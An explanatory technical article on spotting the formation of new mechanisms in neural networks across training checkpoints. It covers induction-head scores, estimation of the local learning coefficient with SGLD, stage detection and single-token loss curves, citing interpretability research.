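# Detecting new mechanisms in neural networks by comparing training checkpoints, without singular learning theory

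## What does it mean to find a new mechanism by comparing checkpoints?

Checkpoint comparison is a way of studying how a neural network develops during training. Researchers save copies of the network at intervals, take the same measurement on every copy, and look for the point where it changes. They often want to know when the network acquired a new mechanism, meaning a set of internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a continuation that appeared earlier in the text. Some researchers take their measurement from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Methods that don't use this theory work directly with the network's errors, outputs or internal activity.

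Much of this work concerns language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 4.6 nats for a probability of one in a hundred.

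Each training step computes the average loss on a batch of text and shifts the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights after some step. Anyone who has the file can run the network as it was at that step on any text, so researchers can apply new measurements to old training runs if someone kept the checkpoints. Papers count training time in steps or in tokens, and the number of tokens in one step is the batch size times the context length.

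Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of activations, called a representation, for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head gives that position and the earlier ones attention weights that add up to one, and brings in information mostly from the positions with the largest weights. It adds the result to the vector already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the representation into logits.

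### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

A measurement can change across checkpoints because the network's outputs changed, its representations changed, or a new mechanism formed. These often happen together, but they don't have to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that produces a particular behaviour. They use "circuit" to mean a description of a mechanism as a graph of components with information flowing between them.

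A model's behaviour can change without a new mechanism forming. For example, a few training steps might alter only the final matrix, so that one common word gets a slightly higher logit everywhere. The outputs would change, but every representation before that matrix would stay the same. The choice of score can also make a small change look large. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right, and whether each token is right is independent of the others. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 95% then raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%. Barez and colleagues accept that such scores explain some reports of sudden new abilities, but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures such as the loss on single examples.

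Representations can also change while the computation stays the same. No operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so if we rotate all the vectors in the stream, and rotate the weights of every component that reads from or writes to it to match, the network will compute exactly what it did before. A number-by-number comparison would still show large changes.

A mechanism can form without any change in behaviour. The usual example is grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. The circuit that generalises grows during the plateau before that rise. The survey describes something similar in factual recall, where attention circuits formed during a plateau and rapid improvement followed. The representations do change in such cases, at least on inputs that activate the new circuit. But a circuit for copying repeated text does little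 on text without repeats, so comparing representations on such text could easily miss it.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence of when a mechanism forms. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter model to follow chains of relations between entities. On English-like sentences, the model needed 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations, then only 8 more to master chains of four. Over those 13,055 epochs, its accuracy on chains of four never rose above 3 out of 40. The model may have been building machinery that it later reused for the longer chains, but the accuracy curve can't show whether it was. This is a single-author preprint on a very small model, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on size.

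### The induction circuit as the standard case

To test a detector, researchers need a mechanism whose formation they can date by other means. The usual choice is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its effect with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which repeats the name Dursley. The vocabulary of the two-layer model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits this name into "D", "urs" and "ley". With that split, when "D" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "D" and predicts "urs".

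When the name first appears, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from "ley" mostly to the token just before it, "urs", and copies that token's identity into the representation of "ley". That representation now records both that the current token is "ley" and that "urs" came before it.

Some sentences later, the model reaches "urs" again and must predict the next token. An induction head in a later layer compares the current token, "urs", with the information stored at each earlier position about which token came before it. This matches at the first "ley", so the head attends there. It then copies that token's identity into the output, which raises the logit of "ley".

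The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. It also tends to predict the wrong token when a repeated token is followed by something new. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss on the first "Mrs Potter" went up when the circuit formed, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two scores date the circuit, and both come straight from the attention weights. Write $A^{(h)}_{i,j}$ for the attention that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$. The previous-token score is the average attention to the position immediately before, over a text of $T$ tokens:

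$$\text{Previous}(h)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}A^{(h)}_{i,\,i-1}$$

The prefix-matching score requires a sequence of $s$ random tokens, followed by the same sequence again up to its last token but one. In the form that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) give in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, it is

$$\text{Prefix}(h)=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A^{(h)}_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

When a sequence of four random tokens is repeated, position 5 has the same token as position 1, so an induction head at position 5 should attend to position 2. The score averages that attention weight with the weights from position 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4, so a perfect induction pattern scores 1. The tokens are random so that knowledge of common phrases can't help. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more,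 some as high as 0.98.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which must be measured separately. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found the two measurements so highly correlated that they mainly reported the prefix-matching score. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because published definitions differ slightly. The formula above measures attention to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, while Hoogland and colleagues describe their prefix score as attention to the earlier copy itself.

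Olsson and colleagues placed the formation of induction heads between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using long contexts, as measured by the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th, which grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, which has about 3 million parameters, the previous-token scores rose between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and the prefix-matching scores between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The weights show that even before step 6,500, the later heads had begun to read from the part of the residual stream that the earlier heads write to. So even this well-understood circuit has no single point of emergence, and researchers have to choose a convention for dating it. Aoyama and colleagues fit a line with several bends to the curve of the prefix-matching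 score and use the first bend.

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models to test whether the circuit causes the better use of context, which timing alone couldn't prove. In the attention-only models, nearly all of the benefit from context depended on induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token into its matching. One-layer models, which otherwise never form the circuit, then became better at using context. For their large models they had only correlations, from 14 or 15 checkpoints each. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) links the circuit more closely to the training loss, in a minimal task where 19 quantities describe the model. Three of them make up the induction head, and training only those three produced very similar dynamics.

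But learning from context involves more than one ability and more than one mechanism. Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model while leaving out of the loss every token that an induction circuit could predict, 31.7% of the total. The model formed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended 66% below that of an ordinary model. Yet it did about as well as the ordinary model (19.5% correct against 20.6%) on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples in the prompt, it did better than the ordinary model (22.1% against 15.1%). So the checkpoint at which a model starts to do well on such tasks would mark the arrival of something other than the induction circuit.

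### What the methods read

The prefix-matching score works because researchers had already reverse-engineered the circuit. The methods in the table are candidates for the harder case where nobody has done that.

| Method | What it reads at each checkpoint | Must a researcher name the property first? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping tokens by their loss curves | The loss on each of many single tokens | No |
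| Splitting the loss by directions in weight space | Changes in the loss on single examples, along the directions in which the weights move | No |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of representations arrange the same inputs | Representations | No |
| Crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features for two or more checkpoints at once | Representations | No |
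| Probe, a small classifier or regressor that reads a chosen property from a network's activations | Representations, together with labels | Yes |
| Trajectory PCA, which finds the main directions in which outputs move during training | Outputs on fixed inputs | No |
| Local learning coefficient, a measure of how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls | The loss at weights around the current ones | No |

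A probe for grammatical number needs examples labeled singular or plural, and it cannot find a property that nobody has labeled. The other methods in the table are not limited to labeled properties. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the learning coefficient for this reason, as an "unsupervised" alternative to measures that require already understanding the mechanism. They add that someone still has to interpret the changes the coefficient detects.

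Even an unsupervised method's results depend on its inputs. Şahin and colleagues measured the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens across checkpoints of an ordinary model. The gap widened suddenly on the full set of text, but there was no sudden shift when they kept only samples in which copying could predict neither token. A researcher using only the filtered text would have had no reason to suspect a transition.

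### Four tests for a detector

A method produces a signal when the quantity it measures changes across checkpoints in a way that researchers take as a sign of a new mechanism. How much to trust the signal depends on the answers to four questions.

**Does the method detect a mechanism known to have formed?** This is the method's sensitivity, which includes how small a mechanism it can detect. The overall loss curve is sensitive enough for induction heads, whose formation leaves a visible bump. But Olsson and colleagues point out that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve, and Barez and colleagues warn that a smooth loss curve is not evidence that nothing happened. A method that searches for jumps in single components would also find none in some controlled experiments, where many heads developed induction-like behaviour slowly and only their sum changed abruptly.

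Lead time is the number of training steps by which the signal precedes the visible change in behaviour. Aoyama and colleagues saw the prefix-matching score rise slightly before the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences. Part of that lead comes from how accuracy is defined, since a prediction counts as correct only when the right token ranks first. Moving the right token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 therefore doesn't raise accuracy. The right token's average rank improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score.

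The spacing of checkpoints limits what researchers can observe. The OLMo models have public checkpoints every 1,000 steps, but by the first one the model has trained on 4 billion tokens, and the induction heads have probably formed. Researchers also had the benefit of hindsight in nearly all the demonstrations of early warning that Barez and colleagues survey, because they started from the finished network and worked backwards.

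A method for comparing checkpoints should be judged partly by how often it raises a false alarm, which is a signal without a new mechanism. One of Olsson and colleagues' weight-based curves bent at about 5 billion tokens because they had changed the weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. Noise can also cause false alarms. Lam-Muir had fixed in advance a rule for labelling the shape of accuracy curves, and it classed the chains-of-four curve as a climb spread over training, even though 71.3% of the curve's 1,643 points were at zero, including the last. The rule relied on the maximum, so pure noise in a series that long would reliably get the same label. A good control is a network that cannot form the mechanism. For the induction circuit, Olsson and colleagues' ordinary one-layer transformers serve this purpose, and they show no bump in the loss.

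**Does the method identify what changed?** A jump in a single metric shows only when something changed. Losses on individual tokens are more informative, since a researcher can read the tokens that improved and notice, for example, that most of them repeat earlier text. A crosscoder is meant to list the features themselves. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) first uses task accuracy and the correlation of mid-layer activations to pick checkpoints between which something seems to have changed, then uses a crosscoder on those checkpoints to sort the features into new, surviving and vanished ones. The crosscoder is therefore never applied to a transition that both of the first two measures miss.

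## What does the learning coefficient register, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that singular learning theory assigns to each checkpoint. It is low if many small changes to the checkpoint's weights leave the loss almost the same, and high if nearly every small change raises the loss. Researchers have already used the LLC to divide training runs into stages, so the other methods have to be compared with it.

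### Volume and effective dimension

Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $\ell$, a point where no small change lowers the loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$. This volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does, and for small $\varepsilon$ it follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

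The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. In simple cases $m=1$ and the logarithm drops out.

For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weights with loss at most $\varepsilon$ fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For the loss $w_1^4+w_2^4$, the region's width and height both scale with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so its area scales with $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda=1/2$. If we make $\varepsilon$ ten thousand times smaller, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of ten thousand, but the other region's area shrinks only by a factor of a hundred.

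Hoogland and colleagues give a counting rule for sums like these. A weight adds 1/2 to the LLC if the loss depends on it quadratically, 1/4 if quartically, and 0 if the loss doesn't depend on it. Twice the LLC is therefore roughly a count of the weights in use. The steepness of the valley doesn't affect the LLC, since $aw_1^2+bw_2^2+cw_3^2$ has an LLC of 3/2 for any positive $a$, $b$ and $c$.

Neural networks have minima where some weights can change without affecting the loss, partly because their weights multiply one another. Suppose a hidden unit should contribute nothing to the output, and its input weight $w_1$ and output weight $w_2$ are both close to zero. The loss then behaves like $w_1^2w_2^2$, so when either weight is exactly zero, changing the other has no effect on the loss. The LLC at the origin is 1/2, with multiplicity 2. It would be 1 if the loss were $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, with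 each weight contributing independently.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extends this kind of calculation to several spare units. For a network with one input, one output and two spare units with the smooth "swish" activation function, the upper bound is 3/4, although the spare units have four weights in total. Exact values are known for only a few kinds of network. Bounds like Kurumadani's help to check estimates, but researchers have to estimate the LLC of a transformer by sampling.

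### From the definition to an estimate

Lau and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It perturbs the weights around the checkpoint and measures how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_n$ is the average loss on them, and $\beta$ is a setting called the inverse temperature. The expectation is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

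$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely. The second makes distant weights unlikely, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly.

This recovers the exponent because of the volume law. If we ignore the distance term and the logarithm, the density of weight-space volume at excess loss $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$, and the sampling probability multiplies it by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The excess loss therefore has a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying that mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

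Nobody can draw such samples directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Researchers approximate them with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. A chain of steps starts at the checkpoint, and each step computes

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{batch}}(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\right]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss on a small batch of data, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The vector $\xi$ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step, and $\eta$ is the step size. The average batch loss along the chain estimates the expectation. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint.

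Three settings need tuning:

- **Step size, $\eta$.** If it is too large, the estimates blow up. If it is too small, the chain ends before its average loss has settled.
- **Pull towards the checkpoint, $\gamma$.** If it is too weak, the chain escapes to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which drags the estimate down and can make it negative. If it is too strong, the weights hardly move and noise swamps the difference in loss.
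- **Inverse temperature, $\beta$.** Theory suggests $1/\log n$, but with a large dataset this forces very small steps. Hoogland and colleagues replaced $n\beta$ by $m/\log m$, where $m$ now stands for the batch size. With their batches of 100, a chain whose loss averages one nat above the checkpoint's gives an estimate of 21.7.

Sampling settings that work for the finished network can fail on an earlier checkpoint, so Hoogland and colleagues tested their settings on several checkpoints. They recommend plotting the running estimate against the number of steps to see whether a chain has diverged, escaped or not yet settled. They also used the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

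### Why a plateau might mark a stage

The LLC's link to stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. With $n$ examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F_n\approx n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With $n$ training examples, the second solution has an advantage of $0.01n$ for its better fit and a penalty of $20\log n$ for its extra complexity. These are equal at roughly 20,000 examples. The learner favours the simpler solution until $n$ passes that number, when belief moves quickly to the more accurate one, so the loss falls and the LLC rises.

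Gradient descent doesn't maintain a distribution of beliefs as Bayesian learning does, and how the two are related remains an open problem. Hoogland and colleagues rely on an analogy between them. An earlier study of small autoencoders supports the analogy, because sudden changes in the estimated LLC accompanied transitions under both kinds of learning. They expect a larger network to change more gradually but to pause between changes. So they smooth the LLC curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and place a boundary between stages wherever the slope is close to zero.

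### The stages of a small language model

In the two-layer language model, this procedure put stage boundaries near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for changes in the model that coincided with these stages.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Its predictions came close to bigram statistics, the frequencies with which each token follows the current one |
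| 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and to predict common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, while the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions late in the context improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Good independent evidence supports the boundary at step 900. The model fit the bigram frequencies best around then, within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible value. Deleting the information about token positions barely changed the loss until that step, but increased it afterwards. The model then needed positions to predict, for example, the last piece of "Linux", which its vocabulary splits into "L", "in" and "ux".

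The LLC's fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is harder to interpret. In the Bayesian example, a new and better solution raises the LLC, but here the LLC fell while half of the induction circuit was forming. Looking only for rises would have missed that half. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be the cause, but they did not establish this. The curve also does not separate all the changes within a stage. For instance, the first connections between the two kinds of head appeared during the same rise in which the model learned common token sequences.

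The LLC also fell in a one-layer model from the same study, between steps 400 and 900, although that model cannot form the induction circuit. A fall in the LLC therefore evidently isn't specific to induction, and nobody closely investigated what caused this one. In both models, the fall came before a noticeable bump in the loss, which suggests some lead time.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the two-layer run with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and batch order. The first four stages appeared every time. The last stage split in two in three of the five runs, but LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers drew no conclusion from the split. The repeats show that the stage boundaries are reproducible, but the researchers compared only loss and LLC curves across them, so the detailed match between boundaries and mechanisms comes from one run.

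Finding the stages first and then searching for changes to explain them is also somewhat risky, because a large enough set of measurements will usually include a change that seems to fit. The search found no such change for the fifth stage, which is mildly reassuring.

### A regression transformer and the comparison with curvature

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a synthetic task. Each sequence contains pairs $(x_k,y_k)$, where $y_k$ is the inner product of $x_k$ with a hidden vector, plus noise. The hidden vector changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

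In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to answer close to zero for every input, which is the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs. From then until step 40,000, it learned to use those pairs. The LLC fell during the next two stages, from 40,000 to 126,000 and from 126,000 to 320,000, although performance on typical sequences kept improving. The model became worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. In the last stage, the researchers again found nothing significant. All five seeds produced the same five stages, with very little variation.

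During the two stages of decline, many weights in the final normalisation layer fell close to zero. These weights rescale the components of the representation, so when one reaches zero, some of the weights that act on that component lose their effect. By the counting rule, this lowers the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, but the argument strictly requires weights that are exactly zero, not just close to it. Someone looking for new mechanisms would treat these two boundaries as candidates, but they mark, at least in part, a simplification of mechanisms the model already had.

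They also compared the LLC with the more familiar Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction near a checkpoint. At the origin the Hessian is zero for both $w_1^4+w_2^4$ and $w_1^2w_2^4$, so it cannot distinguish them, although their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. In the regression transformer, the researchers tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and its trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions. The LLC and the curvature rose together at first. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose while the LLC fell. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

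This result needs some care, because the boundaries that the Hessian measures failed to detect were set using the LLC. A fairer comparison would date the changes by a third method. Changes in the normalisation weights and in behaviour give the boundaries some independent support, but the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the ordinary loss curve, so finding those two did not require the LLC.

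### A test with known phases

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) dated the changes without the LLC. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. Because there are only 14,520 possible states, they could compute the whole policy and its exact regret, meaning how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

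In most runs the policy passed through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path there. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the mean LLC estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The estimate jumped at the transitions between phases, where the regret also fell sharply. Elliott and colleagues don't claim that the estimate jumps before the regret falls.

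The LLC responds to something in the weights that behaviour doesn't reveal. On 23 runs that contained all three phases, the researchers rejected a linear relation between the LLC and the regret ($p\approx0.0001$). That test leaves curved relations open, but in every run the LLC also drifted downwards within the last phase while the policy and the regret hardly changed, which counts against those too. The total size of the weights rose steadily throughout, without steps. In this case, though, the LLC was responding to a slow simplification after the policy had been learned.

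### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never one. The loss still decreases in some direction, so a sampling chain should move in that direction and reach a loss below the checkpoint's.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising that the estimator works at all under these conditions. They defend its use mostly with empirical evidence. Lau and colleagues had recovered correct values from trained weights that may not have been exact minima, the autoencoder study had obtained sensible results throughout training, and Hoogland and colleagues' own estimates were stable once the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They speculate that a checkpoint might be in equilibrium with respect to some function other than the loss, but leave the question open.

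A calculation in one dimension shows what the stronger pull does. If the loss near the checkpoint is a straight slope of steepness $g$, perfect sampling gives

$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}$$

The slope produces a negative error, and a larger $\gamma$ shrinks it. But $\gamma$ also changes how the estimator counts directions that have no slope. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hu^2$ at distance $u$ from the checkpoint, the estimate is

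$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

The exact LLC would be 1/2 for any positive curvature $h$. With the values Elliott and colleagues used, $n\beta=1000$ and $\gamma=200$, a direction with $h=10$ contributes 0.49 to the estimate, one with $h=0.2$ contributes 0.25, and one with $h=0.01$ contributes about 0.02. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions that are steep relative to the pull. It differs from the trace of the Hessian, which a few very steep directions can dominate. But the estimated LLC can change because many shallow directions become steeper, even if the exact LLC stays the same.

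A smaller mismatch is that the theory assumes independent examples, whereas a transformer's loss combines predictions at every position of the same sequence. Hoogland and colleagues compared estimates using the two versions of the loss in the regression model. The checkpoints ranked in the same order under both, and the values nearly agreed at every checkpoint except the final one.

### How reliable is the sampling?

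Even at a true minimum, the chain may not draw the right samples. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. Deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several matrices in turn, break this assumption because their loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, where $N$ is the number of matrices. There is no proof that the chains converge for these networks, let alone for transformers.

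Mathematicians can calculate the exact LLC of deep linear networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland used these networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, to test five samplers. Plain SGLD could be accurate on average, but only at step sizes where a significant share of the runs diverged. A version with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. It also identified more reliably which of two networks had the higher LLC. This comparison matters most when researchers track a training run, because they want to know whether the LLC went up or down.

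Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima, where the LLC is lowest, but was accurate at more typical ones. The preconditioned version overestimated it at the typical ones. Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD for their transformers. If the same bias exists there, the estimated LLC will fall too far when a network moves towards a more degenerate region. The fall would still be real, but its size would be hard to interpret.

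Sampling can also fail without an obvious sign. In a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values, while the preconditioned version broke down visibly when its step size was too large. Nobody knows the correct LLC for that model, so this comparison relies on how consistent the estimates are. Elliott and colleagues, who used the preconditioned sampler, warn that any chain with a constant step size probably retains some bias, however long it runs.

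### Where the boundaries fall

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the stage boundaries: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure the slope against the training step or its logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must come (the tolerance). A peak or a trough is easy to locate because the slope changes sign there. If the curve rises, pauses and rises again, the slope may never reach zero, so whether the pause counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance.

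The choice of time axis also affects which of those pauses count as plateaus. The slope against the logarithm of the step number equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so the same gentle rise looks a hundred times steeper at step 100,000 than at step 1,000, and only the earlier rise might pass as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the procedure finds the stages automatically once someone has fixed the settings. That removes human judgment from placing each boundary, but not from choosing the settings. Agreement across five seeds shows that the result is stable under one set of choices, but comparing results across different tolerances would be a stronger test.

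### Refined coefficients for single heads and kinds of data

An LLC for the whole network combines the contributions of all its weights, so a small mechanism can easily go unnoticed. Hoogland and colleagues expect plateaus to separate only "macroscopic" changes, such as the onset of in-context learning. Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a narrower measure, the refined LLC, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, and used it to follow how heads in a language model took on different roles during training.

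The weight-refined LLC uses the same estimator but varies only one component, such as a single attention head, and holds the rest of the network at its checkpoint values. This gives one curve per head, showing which heads change and when. The values don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the example of the spare hidden unit, where the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, holding either weight at zero makes the loss flat in the other. Each weight alone therefore has an LLC of 0, while the pair has an LLC of 1/2. So a mechanism that depends on several components changing together may be hard to detect when each is measured alone. The choice of sampler is also especially important for this version, because Hitchcock and Hoogland found plain SGLD inconsistent over training when applied to single heads.

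The data-refined learning coefficient uses the same network but measures the loss only on a chosen kind of input, such as computer code. This could show that a change matters for code and not for other text. It also makes the problem of minima worse, because weights trained on all kinds of text need not be at a minimum of the loss on code alone.

The cheese experiment avoided much of that problem, because a policy that is optimal for cheese anywhere is also optimal for cheese in the corner. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLC using only states with the cheese in the corner. The middle and last phases both have zero regret on those states, so performance cannot distinguish them. The estimate still often spiked or suddenly changed slope at the transition between them. But the estimates varied much more, within and between runs, than those made on the training distribution.

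## What do the loss curves of single tokens reveal?

The data-refined LLC requires choosing a kind of text in advance, and its estimates are noisy. It is simpler to run every checkpoint on the same text and record the loss on each token.

Researchers first set aside a validation set, text the network never trains on, so the network can't lower its loss by memorising the text. They run each checkpoint on this text and store the losses in a table with one row per token and one column per checkpoint. Each row is the loss curve of one token in one context, so a word that appears in two sentences has two curves.

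A researcher can then fit a simple curve to each row to find when the loss fell, or use a clustering algorithm to group rows with similar shapes. Principal component analysis can also summarise the table. The researcher then reads the tokens that improved together and looks for what they have in common.

### How an average hides steps

Suppose a validation set contains four equally large groups of tokens. The loss on each group starts at 5 nats and ends at 1 nat, but the groups are halfway down at different steps: 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. If $\tau$ is the halfway step, let the loss at step $t$ be

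$$1+\frac{4}{1+(t/\tau)^6}$$

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.48 |
| 2,000 | 1.06 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 2.50 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 3.00 | 1.52 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

Group 1's loss makes 80% of its drop between about steps 690 and 1,440 and is nearly flat before and after. But the average loss falls by about one nat each time the step count doubles between 1,000 and 8,000, so it is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the step. If the four drops were much sharper, the average would look like a staircase. Real text has far more than four kinds of token, though, and with enough groups even very sharp drops blend together. A drop in a small group can also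 be too small to see in the average. If the loss on one token in 10,000 falls by 3 nats, the average falls by only 0.0003 nats.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

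Their model also explains why the overall loss follows a power law. Suppose the $k$-th most common subtask appears with frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and the number of steps the network needs to learn it is inversely proportional to that frequency. After $S$ steps, the network has learned roughly the $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ most common subtasks, and the remaining loss is proportional to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With their value of $\alpha=0.4$, the exponent is about −0.29.

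### Early studies of single-token curves

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied single tokens across checkpoints of OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) over training and labelled the perplexity as falling, rising or stagnant. These labels covered only about 60% of tokens because the other curves fluctuated too much.

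A 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting some tokens over most of its training. In larger models, the perplexity of the same tokens rose and then fell. The curves of differently sized models largely overlapped when Xia and colleagues plotted them against overall perplexity instead of training time, which suggests that all the models went through similar changes. But the researchers found it hard to say what these tokens had in common, even with their contexts in view, so tokens can change together without revealing much about what the model learned.

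Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tested how consistent the loss curves of single tokens are across training runs. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different initial weights and a different order of training text, and recorded the loss on a million tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. Because many curves had several peaks and dips, they fitted each one with a curve made of 25 straight segments. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the logarithm of the training step at which the fitted curve first falls halfway from chance level to its lowest point.

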